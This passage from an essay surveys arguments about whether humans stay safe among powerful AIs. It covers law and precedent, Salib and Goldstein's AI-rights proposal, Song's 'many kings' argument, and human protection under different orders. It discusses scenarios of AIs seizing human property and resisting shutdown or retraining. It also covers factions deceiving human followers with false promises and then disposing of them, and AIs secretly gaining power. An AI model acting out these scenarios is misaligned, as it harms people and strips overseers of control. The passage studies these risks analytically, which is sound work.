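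Filan doubts that they would. AIs might agree to exclude only those who produce nothing, and any AI still useful would feel safe. Assadi replies that newer models will eventually make today's AIs useless too, leaving them in the same position as people, with savings but no work. Filan points out that AIs may be easier to upgrade than people, so they might never expect to become useless. Assadi thinks people could be upgraded too, but Yudkowsky and Soares consider it unrealistic to augment people enough to compete with superintelligence.

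Filan also worries that one robbery could start a chain reaction. In his example, a hundred AIs act independently, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human property even though it would be unwise. The chance that at least one does is 39 per cent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, and suggests that the other AIs might police the offender to protect the whole system.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that robbery is easier when a clear line separates the victims from everyone else. Such a line gives the robbers an obvious group to side with and an obvious place to stop, so those on the safe side have less reason to fear being next. Because the line between AIs and people is so clear, the essay recommends having many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, and warns against giving people and AIs separate laws.

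The Cherokee are a difficult case for those who rely on shared law. They had taken up modern farming, as Thomas Jefferson wanted, and had a government similar to the American one. In 1832 they won a Supreme Court ruling against Georgia, but in 1838 the army drove most of them from their land anyway. Assadi argues that removing them was irrational, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American offers and the later wars were costly. But the United States won those wars and kept the land, while white Americans' property stayed secure. Racial prejudice had made it clear whose property could be taken, and most voters knew that theirs was safe.

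Assadi expects AIs to keep judging each other by past behaviour, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. Better ways to inspect these networks would help AIs keep their promises and stay at peace with each other, but could make people less safe, because AIs could then rob people without alarming one another.

The argument so far has assumed that no AI cares about people. An AI that acted faithfully for a human principal could bargain and inspect a joint successor on that person's behalf. In the AI Futures Project's story, people keep Earth and a quarter of space only because Elara-3 takes part in the negotiations. Assadi thinks that paying AIs wages would encourage companies to build faithful ones, since a company would recover its training costs only if its AIs chose to pay it back. But this would reward loyalty to the company, and most people don't own an AI company. In *Chalmers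 Reply #2*, Hanson prefers contracts in which older generations pay younger ones to preserve particular loyalties. He thinks this would be easier than proving that every future AI will have good values.

### What trade could add

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article by Salib and Goldstein (2026), starts from the fact that companies own their AIs. A company has reason to switch off or retrain an AI whose goals differ from its own, and a capable AI has reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by trying to destroy the other, although both would prefer peace.

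Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to start a war would be useless, because nobody would be left to sue if one side broke it. But people could trade computing power to AIs for, say, a cure for a cancer. Once each side expected many years of such deals, it would have more to lose by destroying the other. Each would still attack if it expected an attack, but Salib and Goldstein hope that legal rights would signal that people meant to cooperate.

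Trade between AIs and people can continue even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can do research worth $1,000 or repair ten servers, while a person can repair one. In the time the AI needs for one repair, it could do $100 worth of research, so it gains by paying a person $50 to do the repair. But if the electricity and land that supported the person for that hour would let the AI do another $150 worth of research, the AI would gain more by taking those resources. Salib and Goldstein accept that trade could fail if AIs ran short of something people need to live, such as energy.

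They also accept that their proposal would do nothing against an AI so powerful that it could win a war while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. The proposal is meant for moderately powerful AIs, and they want to keep AIs at that level for as long as possible. They would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their affairs fully private, and would impose heavy penalties for secretly gaining power. People could also keep war damaging to AIs, for example with a system that would cripple advanced chip production in an emergency. Even an off switch that worked only sometimes would help.

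Assadi's proposal doesn't require AIs to want human labour, but it depends more heavily on AIs fearing each other. Trade could protect people while they still have something to sell, and fear of precedent could protect them after that.

### Song's many kings

Song, an independent researcher, argues in *The Many Kings Problem* that people may survive because AIs capable of removing them could never agree to do so. The "kings" are powerful AIs, none with the authority to settle disputes among the others.

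In one example, AIs share energy and computing power under stable rules. A group of them correctly judges that its work is essential to everyone's survival, and takes more than its share. The AIs must now decide who may declare an emergency, who reviews the claim and whether it sets a precedent. Facts alone can't settle these questions, so smarter AIs would find better arguments for each side without coming closer to agreement. Song thinks competition would also keep them from agreeing, because a faction that sticks to its principles whatever the evidence is harder to pressure in bargaining and so would outlast more flexible ones.

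Song also thinks AIs might ask people to referee a dispute when continuing it would be worse for the AIs. People would be better suited to slow questions, such as what a founding rule means, than to emergencies that AIs must resolve in a fraction of a second.

Rivals sometimes choose a weak arbiter. In 1885 Germany and Spain asked Pope Leo XIII, who had no army that could threaten either, to mediate their dispute over the Caroline Islands in the Pacific. He recognised Spanish rule and gave Germany trading rights, and the islanders had no say. AIs could likewise keep a few humans to judge their disputes and take everything from the rest of humanity.

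The larger problem with Song's argument is that AIs can harm people without agreeing with each other. A single faction that controlled a power grid could cut off a city's electricity. The other factions might stop it, but by Song's reasoning they would struggle to agree whether they should. People could also die in a war between factions.

Parties with opposed principles can still make a deal. In August 1939 Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union secretly agreed to divide Poland, and both had invaded it within four weeks. They had resolved none of their ideological differences, and Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later.

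Song concedes that some factions might have no use for people, who would then depend on other factions being strong enough to restrain them. Song also concedes that AIs could remove their disagreements by merging their weights or by training one model to imitate another. Song thinks this is a serious possibility today because a few companies with overlapping infrastructure build the most advanced AIs. Under these conditions, Song no longer expects many rival AIs to be the natural outcome. The argument therefore supports keeping AIs varied and independent, but gives little reason to expect them to stay that way.

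### Who would protect people under each order

Under one central authority, people's safety would depend on that authority's goals. If its goals were good, it could protect people better than any other order, because it could stop every other AI from harming them, but if they were bad, people would have nobody to turn to. If a few people controlled the authority, everyone else would depend on them in the same way. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans". He added that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of a few leading AIs, about ten minds would decide almost everything.

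A few rival AIs might compete for human support while people still owned chips, ran power stations and commanded armies. A commenter on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk* expects each faction to win followers with persuasive false promises, and the AIs to dispose of those followers once the conflict is over. People would be safer if at least one rival, not necessarily the strongest, was faithful to them and powerful enough that the others had to bargain with it. With a fifth of all power, it might secure roughly a fifth of the resources, far more than people need to live well. But it would have to keep up with rivals that spent nothing on people, and people would have to survive any war.

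If AIs governed by voting and people had no vote, people would be in a similar position to foreign residents. Salib and Goldstein note that American courts enforce the contracts of immigrants who can't vote. Governments benefit from doing business with such groups, so they rarely tax them so heavily that their rights become worthless. People would lose this protection as they ran out of things to sell.

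Giving people a vote might not help for long, because AIs that copied themselves could soon outnumber them. Even a small share of the votes could matter when AIs disagreed. If two groups of AIs held 48 and 47 per cent of the votes and people held 5, people would decide every vote on which the two groups were opposed. But the two groups could still vote together to take people's property. People would be safe only if they and the AIs that voted faithfully for them kept enough votes to block this and enough power to enforce the result.

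With many centres, people could look for one that treated them well. In the delegation model, a centre benefits from having members because they help pay its costs, so only people with something to contribute, such as savings or land, would have any bargaining power. Having many centres might also blur the line between people and AIs if most groups included both, since a group that robbed its human members would be robbing the partners of its AI members. Brin (2026), in *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence*, hopes for a similar order, with enough kinds of AI to hold each other accountable and people included as far as they are able. He suggests that AIs might choose this order after seeing no sign of life in space and concluding that concentrated power had led other civilisations to stagnate, though that is a very speculative reason for them to give up power.

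People would also need protection from centres they hadn't joined. A centre could take a town's water without losing any members if the townspeople belonged to another group. Their safety would depend on a rule binding every centre and on enforcers willing to defend people who could offer them nothing in return.
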